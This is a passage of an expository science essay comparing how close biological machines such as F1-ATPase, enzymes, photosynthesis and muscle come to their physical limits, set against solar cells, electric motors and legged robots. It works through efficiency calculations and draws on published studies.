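F1 on its own breaks ATP down and uses the energy to turn its shaft. Hiroyuki Noji and colleagues demonstrated this in 1997 by attaching a fluorescent filament to the shaft and watching it spin, as *Thermodynamics and kinetics of the FoF1-ATPase* recounts. In *How Does F1-ATPase Generate Torque?* (2022), Noji and Ueno put the motor's torque at about 40 piconewton-nanometres and its work per ATP at about 80. This work is about 20 times the thermal energy $kT$ and nearly all of the ATP's *free energy*, the part of its energy that can do work.

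Suppose the motor turns against a load with torque $N$, and each ATP, with free energy $\Delta\mu$, produces exactly one third of a turn ($2\pi/3$ radians). Its efficiency is the work done on the load divided by the free energy used:

$$\eta=\frac{N\cdot 2\pi/3}{\Delta\mu}.$$

Efficiency rises in proportion to the load and reaches 1 at the torque $N_s$ that just stops the motor. *Efficiencies of a molecular motor* (2012) found the same pattern in a detailed model of F1. *Thermodynamic efficiency and mechanochemical coupling of F1-ATPase* (2011) found experimentally that the motor's maximum work per step is nearly equal to the free energy of one ATP under a broad range of conditions, which means an efficiency close to 1.

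But a stopped motor delivers no power. If drag is all that limits its speed, the speed is $(N_s-N)/\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ measures the drag, and the power delivered to the load is

$$P=\frac{N(N_s-N)}{\Gamma}.$$

Power is greatest when the load $N$ is half of $N_s$, the load that stops the motor, but efficiency there is only 50%. *F1 rotary motor of ATP synthase is driven by the torsionally-asymmetric drive shaft* (2016) objects to the usual efficiency figure on similar grounds, because the motor's useful output is zero both when it has no load and when the load stops it.

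Toyabe and Muneyuki (2012), in *Single molecule thermodynamics of ATP synthesis by F1-ATPase*, tested the motor making ATP, the direction that matters most to a cell. They fixed single F1 molecules to glass, attached a pair of tiny beads to each shaft and used an electric field to turn the shaft and drive ATP synthesis. They estimated the work lost to dragging the beads through water by comparing the beads' random movements with their response to small pushes, and subtracted it. The remaining work, which reached the motor, was about equal to the free energy of the ATP, even at 50 turns per second, whereas protons drive the whole machine in this species at only 3 to 4 turns per second.

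The motor itself wasted very little energy, but turning the beads against drag wasted a lot. With the drag that Toyabe and Muneyuki measured, turning the beads at 50 turns per second takes at least 49 $kT$ per ATP, while the ATP stores about 18 $kT$, so no more than about 27% of the applied work ended up in ATP. At 5 turns per second, the same calculation gives a limit of 79%. These percentages don't apply in a living cell, where the shaft has no beads to drag, but they show why a figure of "near 100 percent" is unclear unless the losses it includes are stated.

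The work needed to turn the shaft also depends on how it is driven. *Efficiently driving F1 molecular motor in experiment by suppressing nonequilibrium variation* (Mishima, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a constant torque with a rotating trap that pulls harder when the shaft lags and eases off when it runs ahead. The trap needed less work at every speed tested. Under constant torque the shaft speeds up and slows down, which wastes energy because drag losses grow with the square of speed. With the trap, at 4 to 6 turns per second, the extra work was close to the minimum needed to drag the beads at a steady speed. The elastic connection between Fo and F1 may work like the trap, though Fo is itself a jittery motor.

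Toyabe and Muneyuki's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that every third of a turn makes one ATP, but an earlier experiment with fast magnetic tweezers suggested that some steps make none. The second is that they could separate heat lost by the beads from heat lost by the motor. Neither problem affects their comparison with a mutant F1, which lost a measurable amount of energy internally. Changing a few amino acids made the motor less efficient, so the general design alone doesn't guarantee its efficiency.

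### Motors that walk and motors that swim

Kinesin is a protein that carries cargo along the cell's internal tracks. It moves in 8-nanometre steps, normally using one ATP for each, and stalls at a force of about 6 piconewtons. Multiplying the step length by the stall force gives 48 piconewton-nanometres, or about 60% of the free energy in the ATP. But its real efficiency at stall is zero, because it then steps backwards as often as forwards and keeps using ATP. F1 can turn backwards and recover the ATP, which is a large part of its advantage. Myosin, the motor protein in muscle, also has a stall force close to the most its fuel allows, according to *Theoretical Perspectives on Biological Machines* (2019).

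Like Fo, the motor that turns a bacterium's flagella runs on protons. In *E. coli* it produces a torque of about 1,300 piconewton-nanometres near stall, so one turn does about 8,200 piconewton-nanometres of work. At 150 millivolts, 340 protons carry that much energy. The motor would be about 70% efficient if it used 500 protons per turn and 34% efficient if it used 1,000. The number of protons used per turn is hard to measure, so the flagellar motor is weaker evidence than F1 that biological motors get close to the limit.

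### Why diffusion limits enzymes

An enzyme's *substrate* is the molecule it acts on. In the simplest description, an enzyme E binds its substrate S, and the pair either separates again or produces the product P:

$$E+S\;\underset{k_{-1}}{\overset{k_1}{\rightleftharpoons}}\;ES\;\xrightarrow{k_{cat}}\;E+P.$$

The *turnover number*, $k_{cat}$, is how many substrate molecules one enzyme converts per second when it has as much substrate as it can use. $K_M$ is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme works at half that speed. When substrate is scarce, each enzyme's speed is $k_{cat}/K_M$ times the substrate concentration, so this ratio, the *catalytic efficiency*, measures how well an enzyme uses the molecules that reach it.

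*Optimization of enzyme parameters for fermentative production of biorenewable fuels and chemicals* gives $K_M$ as $(k_{-1}+k_{cat})/k_1$ for this scheme. Therefore

$$\frac{k_{cat}}{K_M}=k_1\,\frac{k_{cat}}{k_{-1}+k_{cat}}\le k_1.$$

The fraction is the chance that a bound substrate becomes product before it escapes. Even if that chance is 1, the enzyme can't work faster than $k_1$, the rate at which it binds substrate. And $k_1$ can't exceed the rate at which diffusion brings substrate to the *active site*, the part of the enzyme where the reaction happens.

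The formula for an absorbing disc on a bacterium, $4Dlc$ molecules per second, gives a rough value for this rate. For a small molecule, the diffusion constant $D$ is about 700 square micrometres per second. With an active site 0.3 nanometres in radius and a concentration of one mole per litre ($6\times10^8$ molecules per cubic micrometre), the disc catches

$$4\times700\times0.0003\times6\times10^8\approx5\times10^8$$

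molecules per second. The limit is therefore roughly $10^8$ to $10^9$ per molar per second. Electrical attraction between enzyme and substrate can raise it, and a substrate that has to arrive in a particular orientation lowers it.

Triose phosphate isomerase, which converts one three-carbon sugar phosphate into another during the breakdown of glucose, comes close to the physical limit. In 1976 John Albery and Jeremy Knowles argued that it had reached catalytic perfection, because nearly every useful encounter with its substrate leads to product, and it became the standard example of a "perfect" enzyme. *A Bird's-Eye View of Enzyme Evolution* (Davidi, Longo and colleagues, 2018) gives it a typical catalytic efficiency above $10^7$, with much higher values in some heat-loving organisms. But the enzyme just before it in the pathway reaches only about $10^3$, and the one just after it about $10^5$.

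### A survey of ordinary enzymes

In *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (2011), Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues collected published measurements for several thousand enzyme–substrate pairs. They didn't select enzymes for being impressive, so their survey is much better evidence of what evolution usually achieves than any list of famous enzymes, which can show only what evolution is able to achieve. Davidi and colleagues later repeated the survey with about twice as many values.

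| Quantity | Median in 2011 | Median in 2018 | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_{cat}$, per second | 14 (1,942 values) | 10 (3,500 values) | about $10^6$ to $10^7$ |
| $k_{cat}/K_M$, per molar per second | $1.3\times10^5$ (1,882 values) | $0.8\times10^5$ (4,451 values) | about $10^8$ to $10^9$ |

BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes and natural substrates* quotes a passage of the 2011 paper that gives the limit on $k_{cat}$ and reports that about 60% of catalytic efficiencies lie between $10^3$ and $10^6$. Davidi and colleagues estimate that only about one in 10,000 encounters between the median enzyme and its substrate yields a product. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiencies form a symmetrical peak. If selection had pushed enzymes in general towards the diffusion limit, the efficiencies would cluster near it.

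The measurements come from many laboratories and conditions, but the errors this introduces are far too small to explain the gap. Turnover numbers measured in test tubes typically differ by a factor of about 3.5 from those inferred for living cells. The average enzyme is probably slower than the measurements suggest, since biochemists have concentrated on the core metabolism of fast-growing microbes, where enzymes are quicker.

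Bar-Even and colleagues found a median turnover number of 79 per second for enzymes in the central metabolism that extracts energy from carbohydrates, and 2.5 per second for those in secondary metabolism, which makes substances such as pigments and toxins. According to BioNumbers, catalytic efficiency differed by a factor of only about six. Even the central enzymes are therefore far from the limit. The difference between the two groups fits the idea that selection is stronger where more material flows through a reaction. Small populations may also leave enzymes unimproved.

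Davidi and colleagues found little support for another possible explanation, that the chemistry is difficult. They compared enzymes that use water to break different kinds of chemical bond. Without enzymes, these reactions run at enormously different speeds, but the enzymes' median turnover numbers were similar. The clear exception was carbonic anhydrase, which combines carbon dioxide with water about 200,000 times per second. Cells need that reaction to be fast because carbon dioxide leaks quickly through membranes.

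The limits of protein as a material also can't account for the whole gap. Davidi and colleagues compared each of 91 *E. coli* enzymes with the fastest enzyme known for a similar reaction in any organism. The median *E. coli* enzyme was about 5% as fast. It could still be close to the best its constraints allow, because a faster version might be harder to regulate or more likely to act on the wrong molecule.

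### Rubisco and the price of speed

Rubisco, the enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide, may face such a trade-off. It sometimes captures oxygen instead, and the plant loses energy and carbon as a result. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are both small, uncharged molecules, and an active site that distinguishes them well may have to hold the reacting molecules so tightly that it releases the product slowly.

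de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues (2025), in *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life*, looked for fast versions that biologists might have missed. They tested nearly 500 rubiscos, mostly from bacteria and other microbes, chosen to cover the enzyme's natural diversity. Combined with earlier measurements, the median was 7 reactions per second at 30 °C. No living organism's rubisco ran much faster than 30, and the record of 33 belonged to a reconstructed ancestor. A model trained on the measurements predicted no more than 26 for any of about 68,000 known sequences.

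The fastest rubiscos tended to come from organisms that concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme or live with little oxygen. A trade-off between speed and selectivity predicts this, because an enzyme in those conditions has less need to be selective. But some rubiscos that evolved without oxygen are slow. De Pins and colleagues suggest that these organisms have little use for a faster enzyme, which is plausible but makes the trade-off harder to test.

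Shared ancestry weakens the case further. Related species have similar rubiscos, so treating each species as independent evidence exaggerates any pattern. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* corrected for this and found that the strongest trade-off, between speed and affinity for carbon dioxide, accounted for only about 21 to 37% of the variation. *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants* reports that rubisco's main gene has changed more slowly than over 98% of other genes, and that the enzyme is still improving. Rubisco may be limited partly by trade-offs and partly by how slowly it evolves. Attempts to improve it in the laboratory have had limited success, which fits both explanations. Surveys of natural rubiscos can't rule out a better enzyme that never evolved.

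### What engineers can do with enzymes

In *directed evolution*, researchers mutate an enzyme, keep the best variants and repeat. *Evolving the naturally compromised chorismate mutase from Mycobacterium tuberculosis to top performance* describes how this made a weak natural enzyme as active as the best natural ones that do the same job. In the cell, a partner protein both boosts and regulates the weak enzyme, so its low activity without the partner may be a trade-off that allows the cell to control it.

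Designing an enzyme from scratch is harder. *Spiers Memorial Lecture* explains the usual method: researchers calculate the ideal arrangement of chemical groups around the reacting molecule, then search by computer for a protein that can hold those groups in place. The standard test is the Kemp elimination, a reaction in which the enzyme only has to remove a proton from a carbon atom. Early designs had catalytic efficiencies of 0 to 200 per molar per second, according to *Emergence of specific binding and catalysis from a designed generalist binding protein*. Kamerlin (2025), in *Harnessing Conformational Dynamics and Computational Design to Generate Novel Enzymes*, reports about $2\times10^4$ after a computer-guided redesign that needed very few laboratory tests. That is within a factor of about five of the median natural enzyme.

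Combining computer design with directed evolution works better. In *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution*, five rounds of directed evolution turned a computer design into an enzyme that speeds up the reaction more than 100 million times. But the 2026 review *Protein engineering* concludes that even improved computer designs for this reaction remain slower and less efficient than natural enzymes. Natural enzymes are thus mostly better than new engineered ones, but still far below the physical limit.

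F1, the best machine, has a headroom of about 1.0 in work per ATP when it turns slowly against a load. The median enzyme's headroom in catalytic efficiency is roughly 1,000 to 10,000.

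## Photosynthesis compared with solar cells

A leaf contains both kinds of machine described in the last section. The first step of photosynthesis, in which light separates electric charges, works for nearly every photon the leaf absorbs. Later steps depend on slow enzymes such as rubisco, and over a year a crop rarely stores more than 1% of the solar energy that reaches its field. A good commercial solar panel turns about 25% of the light energy that reaches it into electricity under test conditions.

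### Where the sunlight goes

Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, followed the energy of sunlight through a leaf at 30 °C and subtracted the smallest loss they thought possible at each step. This refined their 2008 analysis, *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy*. They treated C3 and C4 plants separately. Most plants, including rice and soybean, are *C3*, which means rubisco captures carbon dioxide directly from the air inside the leaf. *C4 plants*, such as maize and sugar cane, first concentrate carbon dioxide around rubisco.

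| After this loss | Energy left in a C3 plant | Energy left in a C4 plant |
|---|---|---|
| Light outside the usable wavelengths | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Reflection and transmission | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Excess energy of bluer photons | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Separating charge and making sugar | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Photorespiration | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Respiration | 4.6% | 6.0% |

Leaves can use little light outside the range from 400 to 700 nanometres, roughly the light we see, which excludes half the energy in sunlight. They also reflect or let through about a tenth of the usable light, much of it green. A blue photon at 400 nanometres carries 75% more energy than a red one at 700, but chlorophyll loses the extra as heat almost immediately, so the rest of photosynthesis gets no more energy from a blue photon than from a red one.

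The next loss is the largest after the first. Plants use two light-driven units in series, called photosystems, and each needs one photon to move one electron. Turning one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar takes four electrons, and each has to pass through both photosystems, so the minimum is eight photons. A mole of red photons carries about 175 kilojoules, and eight moles carry about 1,400. The sugar they produce stores 477 kilojoules per mole of carbon. The energy left is therefore

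$$37.2\%\times\frac{477}{1400}\approx12.7\%,$$

which agrees with the table apart from rounding.

C4 plants need at least twelve photons, because concentrating carbon dioxide takes extra ATP. But they avoid most *photorespiration*, the process by which a plant recovers after rubisco captures oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. At 30 °C, photorespiration takes about half the remaining energy in a C3 plant, more than the third that a C4 plant uses to concentrate carbon dioxide. The C4 advantage shrinks as carbon dioxide in the air increases, and according to the 2008 analysis it will disappear near 700 parts per million. The concentration was 380 when the analysis was published.

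Finally, plants burn some of their sugar to grow and maintain themselves. Major crops burn 30 to 60% of it, and Zhu and colleagues assumed 30%.

The resulting ceilings of 4.6% and 6.0% are estimates of what the plant's existing biochemistry could do in ideal conditions. Because its pigments, photosystems and rubisco are taken as given, the ceilings are closer to a constrained optimum than to a physical limit.

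### How close crops come to the ceiling

*Improving crop yield potential* gives photosynthetic efficiencies of about 2% for current C3 crops and 3% for C4 crops under favourable conditions. According to Zhu and colleagues, a modern soybean crop in Illinois stored about 1.5% of the energy in the sunlight it intercepted. Yearly averages are lower because fields lack a full cover of leaves for months. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* puts the average efficiency of all photosynthesis on Earth at 0.25 to 1%.

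A few plants do much better. *Miscanthus*, a tall C4 grass, stored an average of 7.8% of the energy in usable light over a growing season in the field, and an Amazonian grass matched it over a year. That is about 3.8% of the energy in all the sunlight, or nearly two-thirds of the limit for C4 plants.

Published estimates differ on how efficient ordinary crops are in their best weeks. Zhu and colleagues say that the highest observed efficiencies are, with few exceptions, about a third of the theoretical maximum. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) gives 3.5% for C3 plants and 4.3% for C4 plants during rapid growth, which is 70 to 75% of the theoretical maximum for each type. In both reviews, efficiency over a full year is far lower.

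Much of the shortfall comes from leaves receiving more light than they can process. Suppose a leaf takes up carbon dioxide at a rate $A$ when photons arrive at a rate $I$. In dim light $A$ is proportional to $I$, but it can't exceed a maximum, $A_{sat}$, which rubisco and other enzymes set. The uptake per photon therefore obeys

$$\frac{A}{I}\le\frac{A_{sat}}{I}.$$

Once a leaf reaches its maximum rate of photosynthesis, doubling the light halves its efficiency. Zhu and colleagues report that a leaf can use more than 80% of the photons it absorbs in dim light, but as little as 25% in half of full sunlight and less than 10% in full sunlight. The leaf has to get rid of the surplus energy as heat, or the light will damage it.

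Plants absorb some light they can't use, even when the leaves below are short of it. Blankenship and colleagues suggest that this may help a plant by shading its competitors, even though it lowers the total energy stored. A field of paler plants might grow more food, but a single pale plant in a wild meadow could lose out to darker neighbours. Some of the gap between crops and their ceiling may therefore come from judging plants by the total energy they store, which is not what natural selection favoured.

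### An efficient part in an inefficient whole

The *quantum efficiency* of the first step of photosynthesis is the percentage of absorbed photons that produce a stable separation of charge or another stable product. Under the best conditions, it is close to 100%. The longer process that ends in the release of oxygen needs at least eight photons per oxygen molecule. Laboratory measurements give nine or ten, so this process reaches 80 to 90% of the ideal.

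Quantum efficiency measures the fraction of photons used, but not how much of their energy is retained. Zhu and colleagues argue that thermodynamics allows the photosystems to use at most 63% of a red photon's energy for work. *Thermodynamics of primary photosynthesis* disputes that treating photosynthesis as a heat engine implies any such limit. On its account, the efficiency could exceed 98% without competing reactions, but the losses needed to keep the process moving forwards reduce it to about 54%. The two accounts differ on what counts as a physical limit, but on both, a step that uses almost every photon still loses more than a third of the energy.

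The same paper calculates that making sugar and oxygen from eight red photons is about 35% efficient, close to what plants achieve, and concludes that "it may be difficult to improve on evolution". That is a reasonable conclusion about one stage, given the eight photons. It doesn't extend to the plant, because the losses multiply. For a C3 plant, the shares of energy that survive the six steps in the table are

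$$0.487\times0.90\times0.85\times0.34\times0.52\times0.70\approx0.046.$$

Each of the six steps loses at most about two-thirds of the energy it receives, but less than 5% remains after all of them. Light saturation and the months when the ground is bare then reduce this to about 1%.

Photosynthesis also loses energy because its two photosystems absorb nearly the same wavelengths and so compete for light. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this cuts the energy efficiency nearly in half compared with two photosystems that divided the spectrum between them. The pair is a poor design for collecting sunlight, even though each photosystem can work very well by itself. The same researchers suggest that photosynthetic organisms may have inherited some of their chemistry from ancestors that didn't use light.

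### The limit for solar cells

Solar cells also lose energy from photons that are too weak or too strong. A semiconductor has a *bandgap*, the least energy a photon needs to free an electron in it. Photons below the bandgap pass through unused, and any energy above it becomes heat. A smaller bandgap lets the cell absorb more photons but turns more of each one's energy into heat, so efficiency is highest at an intermediate bandgap. Even an ideal cell loses some energy because freed electrons fall back and emit light.

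In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser used these losses to calculate the maximum efficiency of a cell with one light-absorbing material. They got 30% with a simplified solar spectrum. *Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films* (2024) gives 33.7% for today's standard spectrum, with a bandgap of 1.34 electronvolts. This bandgap corresponds to light of about 925 nanometres, a much longer wavelength than most plants can use.

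Silicon's limit is lower, at about 29.4%, mainly because freed charges also lose energy to one another. Bellini (2026), in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, reports a September result of 28.29% that a German institute confirmed. That leaves a headroom of about 1.04. Whole modules, which include the frame and the gaps between cells, are slightly less efficient. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists a record of 26.4% for a silicon module of 1.9 square metres.

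Engineers get past the single-material limit by stacking two materials that, unlike the plant's photosystems, absorb different parts of the spectrum. In the leading design, the upper layer is a perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, and redder light passes through it to silicon underneath. The best certified cell of this kind in 2026 is 35.5% efficient (PV Tech, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). Large cells and modules are harder to make, and the record efficiency for a module of 1.7 square metres is 29.4%. In *Tabulated Values of the Shockley–Queisser Limit for Tandem Solar Cells*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues calculate a limit of about 45% for two layers, so these cells have more room to improve than silicon alone.

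### Comparing stored fuel with stored fuel

Comparing the panel's 25% with the plant's 1% understates how well the plant does. The panel's figure is for bright light at a single moment, while the plant's covers a year. The panel also produces electricity, which must be used or stored at once, whereas the plant makes a fuel that keeps for months.

Blankenship and colleagues made the two tasks more alike by adding an electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Splitting water takes almost exactly as much free energy per electron as making sugar from carbon dioxide and water. They began with the 18% efficiency of a typical module in 2011, allowed for changes in sunlight over the year, and multiplied by an electrolyser efficiency of 80%:

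$$0.18\times0.95\times0.80\approx0.14.$$

A poor match between the panels' voltage and the electrolyser's could waste 20 to 30% of that, leaving 10 to 11% of the sun's energy. The crops in the comparison typically stored no more than 1% over a year, so the panels and electrolyser were at least ten times as efficient. In their best weeks, crops came within a factor of two or three of that system. Microalgae grown in tanks reached 3%.

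The same calculation with a 2026 commercial module, which PV Tech lists as 25.2% efficient, and the same older electrolyser gives 19% before the voltage losses and 13 to 15% after them.

Hydrogen isn't food, and a plant builds complex molecules that no solar cell can make. But solar electricity can also feed microbes that people could eat. Dorian Leger and colleagues calculated in 2021 that such a system could produce over ten times as much protein as any staple crop on the same land, and at least twice as many calories. They projected these yields rather than measuring them on a working farm, and the microbes still do the difficult chemistry.

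A plant also uses some of the energy it captures to build and repair itself, while a solar panel's efficiency leaves out the energy used to make the panel. If respiration takes 30 to 60% of a crop's sugar, adding all of it back would raise the yearly efficiency from 1% to between about 1.4 and 2.5%, still well below the 10 to 11% from 2011. The energy used for growth and upkeep therefore explains only part of the gap, though the need to grow also restricts which materials a leaf can use.

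### Improving the plant

If plants had already reached the best performance their chemistry allows, small genetic changes should rarely make a crop more productive. Photorespiration is a good test because engineers can change how the plant handles the waste from rubisco's errors without changing rubisco itself. Blankenship and colleagues describe an early attempt that put a pathway from *E. coli* into the chloroplasts of *Arabidopsis*, a small laboratory plant. The new pathway recycles the waste inside the chloroplast, where photosynthesis happens, instead of sending it through other parts of the cell as usual.

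In 2019 Paul South and colleagues tested several such bypasses in tobacco. In field trials, the best plants produced over 40% more biomass than unmodified ones. Some of the same researchers later grew potatoes with a similar bypass in the field and found about 30% more tuber mass in a season with heatwaves. These are large gains from a few genes, but tobacco is an easy case because its biomass is mostly leaves and stems, and the potato result needs repeating in more seasons and places.

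Other parts of the leaf also seem to have room for improvement. Zhu and colleagues simulated a C3 crop in which carbon dioxide moved twice as easily from the air spaces inside the leaf to rubisco. Photosynthesis in bright light rose by nearly 20%, with no extra loss of water. They found no evidence of a drawback, although one might appear only in a living plant. They estimate that the improvements they reviewed could together more than double the potential yield of major crops.

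At least part of the gain from extra photosynthesis reaches the harvest. When researchers raised carbon dioxide around soybeans in an open field from 380 to 550 parts per million, photosynthesis rose by about 23% and seed yield by 15%.

Some of this slack may be new. Plants evolved with less carbon dioxide than the air contains now, and Blankenship and colleagues point out that the balance between their enzymes no longer suits the conditions. Farmers also supply water and nutrients that wild plants must compete for, so an engineered crop that does better in a field doesn't show that its wild ancestor was badly designed for its own surroundings. Evolution has also partly remedied photorespiration through C4 photosynthesis. Only 3% of plant species use it, but *Increased bundle‐sheath leakiness of CO2 during photosynthetic induction* credits them with 23% of the carbon that land plants capture.

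More radical changes would raise the limit. Blankenship and colleagues propose replacing one photosystem with a version that uses bacterial pigments and absorbs light out to about 1,100 nanometres. The two photosystems would then divide the spectrum between them, as the layers of a tandem solar cell do, and capture roughly twice as many photons. Bacteria already make these pigments, but no known plant combines the parts in this way.

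The first step of photosynthesis has a headroom of about 1.0 in photons used, meaning it is already close to the limit. A crop that stores 1% of a year's sunlight could store about 5 times as much within its existing biochemistry, a headroom of about 5. Its headroom is about 40 when compared with the theoretical efficiency of splitting water with tandem solar cells.

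## Muscle, legs and biological materials compared with machines

Legs are a good test of biological design because engineers have been building legged robots for decades. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) compared running animals and robots part by part in *Why animals can outrun robots*. The robots' parts were mostly as good as the animals' or better, but the animals ran faster, further and over rougher ground. Robots have since begun to beat people in races on prepared tracks, but they still don't outrun other mammals of their own size.

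### How muscle produces force

A muscle fibre contains overlapping filaments of two proteins, actin and myosin. Small heads on the myosin grip the actin, change shape and pull it a few nanometres. A fresh ATP molecule makes each head let go, and breaking down that ATP resets the head for another pull. Huge numbers of heads do this at different times, so the filaments slide past each other smoothly and the muscle shortens.

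The force depends on how many heads pull side by side, so it grows with the muscle's cross-section. Burden (2024), in *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*, uses a maximum stress (force per area) of 20 to 30 newtons per square centimetre. The work per kilogram in one contraction is the stress $\sigma$ times the strain $\varepsilon$, which is the fraction by which the muscle shortens, divided by its density $\rho$. For a muscle that pulls at 20 newtons per square centimetre while shortening by a fifth,

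$$\frac{W}{m}=\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\rho}=\frac{200{,}000\times0.2}{1{,}060}\approx38\text{ joules per kilogram}.$$

Four such contractions per second would give about 150 watts per kilogram. Real muscles pull with less force the faster they shorten, and most limb muscles produce between 50 and 150 watts per kilogram.

Muscle is much less efficient than the rotary motor in ATP synthase. According to *Cross-bridge mechanics estimated from skeletal muscles’ work-loop responses to impacts*, a fast mouse muscle converts about 21% of an ATP's free energy into work and a slow tortoise muscle about 45%. *Cardiac muscle regulatory units are predicted to interact stronger than neighboring cross-bridges* gives 60 to 70% for heart muscle, but its method gives a high efficiency even when the muscle doesn't shorten and so does no outside work. Wallace Fenn observed in 1923 that frog muscle becomes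 less efficient as it shortens faster. The models in *Effects of cross-bridge compliance on the force-velocity relationship and muscle power output* suggest this is partly because the myosin heads cycle faster and use more ATP.

### Muscle beside motors and engines

An electric motor produces force by passing a current through a magnetic field. It can spin thousands of times a minute, so even a light one can be very powerful. But a leg joint turns slowly and needs a lot of torque, or turning force, so most robots have gears. Many also have springs to absorb the shock of each step.

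| Device | Power (W/kg) | Peak torque (Nm/kg) | Efficiency | Mass counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb muscle | 50–150 | 6–133 | about 30% | mostly the muscle alone |
| Quail flight muscle | 350 | – | – | muscle alone |
| Bare electric motor | about 700–10,000 | 14 | can exceed 90% | motor alone |
| Complete robot joint | 94–426 | 48–164 | below the bare motor's | motor, gears and spring |
| Petrol engine of the robot BigDog | about 410 | – | about 25% | engine, pump, cooling, fuel and tank |

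Burden and colleagues conclude that electric motors produce at least ten times as much power per kilogram as muscle. This is true of the best bare motors, but the three complete joints in the table produce only about as much as muscle, though three is a small sample. For small robots, *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) found an average power density 4.4 times that of the biological equivalents.

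Burden's figure of 175 watts per kilogram for BigDog's engine also needs correcting, because the 15 horsepower and 27 kg given in the same document work out to about 410 watts per kilogram. Larger engines can be more efficient. The 747's gas turbines, for example, are about one-third efficient.

Only the engine's figure includes fuel and cooling. A motor also needs a battery, and it can run at its peak only until it gets too hot. Muscle needs fat, a gut, a heart and lungs, and blood to carry its heat away. Fuel and power systems make up similar shares of body mass in a person and in BigDog. Fat, gut and mitochondria (the parts of cells that make ATP) are about 26% of a person's mass, and engine and fuel are about 25% of BigDog's. The batteries of four electric robots averaged only 9% of the robots' mass.

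Burden and colleagues put the useful energy in fat at 6.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, compared with 2.7 for petrol and 0.2 for batteries. However, the petrol figure is the work an engine produces, while the fat figure is the energy in ATP before muscle uses it. If muscle turns 21 to 45% of that energy into work, a kilogram of fat yields 1.4 to 3.0 kilowatt-hours of work, which is about the same as petrol and still roughly ten times as much as batteries.

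### The cost of moving a kilogram

The *cost of transport* (COT) is the energy a traveller uses, divided by its weight times the distance covered:

$$\text{COT}=\frac{E}{mg\,d}=\frac{P}{mg\,v},$$

where $P$ is average power and $v$ is speed. It is the inverse of the first measure used for flight, apart from a factor of $g$, so a lower value is better. Physics sets no minimum above zero for moving a weight along level ground, because the weight ends up no higher than it began. All the energy goes into losses, and engineers can keep reducing those.

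| Traveller | COT | Kilojoules per kilogram and kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Person cycling at 18 km/h | about 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Ranger, a walking robot | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| Salmon-sized fish swimming | about 0.2 | 2 |
| RAIBO2, a four-legged running robot | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Person walking | about 0.37 | 3.6 |
| Person running | about 0.4 | 4 |
| Trained person swimming | about 1.6 | 16 |

The values for the fish, the human runner and the human swimmer are rough textbook figures. Water supports a fish's weight, and the fish's body moves through it easily, whereas a person has a poor shape for swimming and uses limbs that evolved for land.

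The robots' figures come from research on efficient walking and running. *Zippy* (2025) gives the value for Ranger, which once walked 65 km on a single charge. Burden and colleagues note that Ranger needs a smooth track and that a small rock could trip it. RAIBO2 is more versatile. Its builders at the Korean university KAIST report that it ran a hilly marathon in 4 hours 20 minutes on one charge, using 1.28 kilowatt-hours (*RAIBO2*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They put its cost of transport at 0.25, below a human benchmark of 0.37.

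That comparison starts from electricity for the robot and from food for the person. ATP is a closer match for the electricity in a battery, and about 70% of the energy in food reaches ATP, so measuring from ATP lowers the human figure to 0.26, level with the robot's. If we instead measured from fuel for both, and a power station made the electricity at 50% efficiency, the robot's figure would be at least 0.5 and the person would be more efficient.

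Legs use energy even when they do no useful work, because muscles and motors have to keep pushing to hold the body up. When the legged robot RAIBO2 moved at its most efficient speed, about two-thirds of its measured losses were heat in the motors and their electronics. Friction in the gears, slipping feet and the jolt of each step accounted for most of the rest.

A bicycle avoids many of these losses with the same muscles. The saddle holds up most of the rider's weight, wheels roll without a jolt at every step, and gears let the legs push at a speed that suits them. Suppose a 70 kg rider on a flat road has to overcome about 4 newtons of rolling resistance and 7.5 newtons of air resistance. If 21% of food energy becomes work (70% into ATP, then 30% into movement), riding takes

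$$\frac{4+7.5}{0.21\times70}\approx0.8\text{ kilojoules per kilogram and kilometre}.$$

The rider's resting metabolism adds about 0.2. The total is roughly a quarter of what running takes, with the same muscle. The muscle's performance depends on the bicycle and the road, and on rocks or in deep mud a runner does better than a cyclist.

Robots also use less energy on wheels. *WaveForward* (2026) tested a four-legged robot on the same campus route with ordinary feet and with unpowered casters. The robot used 91 watt-hours on feet and 41 on casters, partly because the casters let it coast downhill. The paper also claims an 89% lower cost of transport, which is hard to reconcile with a 55% energy saving over the same route.

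### Why better parts didn't make better runners

Burden and colleagues divided running animals and robots into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. The engineered subsystems matched or outperformed the biological ones on most measures. Carbon-fibre frames were stiffer and stronger for their weight than bone. Strain gauges could detect far smaller deformations than any animal's sensors, and network cables carried signals with far less delay than nerves.

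Animals did have some advantages besides the energy in their fat. They have thousands of touch and stretch sensors, while a robot typically has one angle sensor per joint. They also have many more neurons than the brain-like chips used for comparison. Burden and colleagues doubt that the extra neurons explain much, because some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400.

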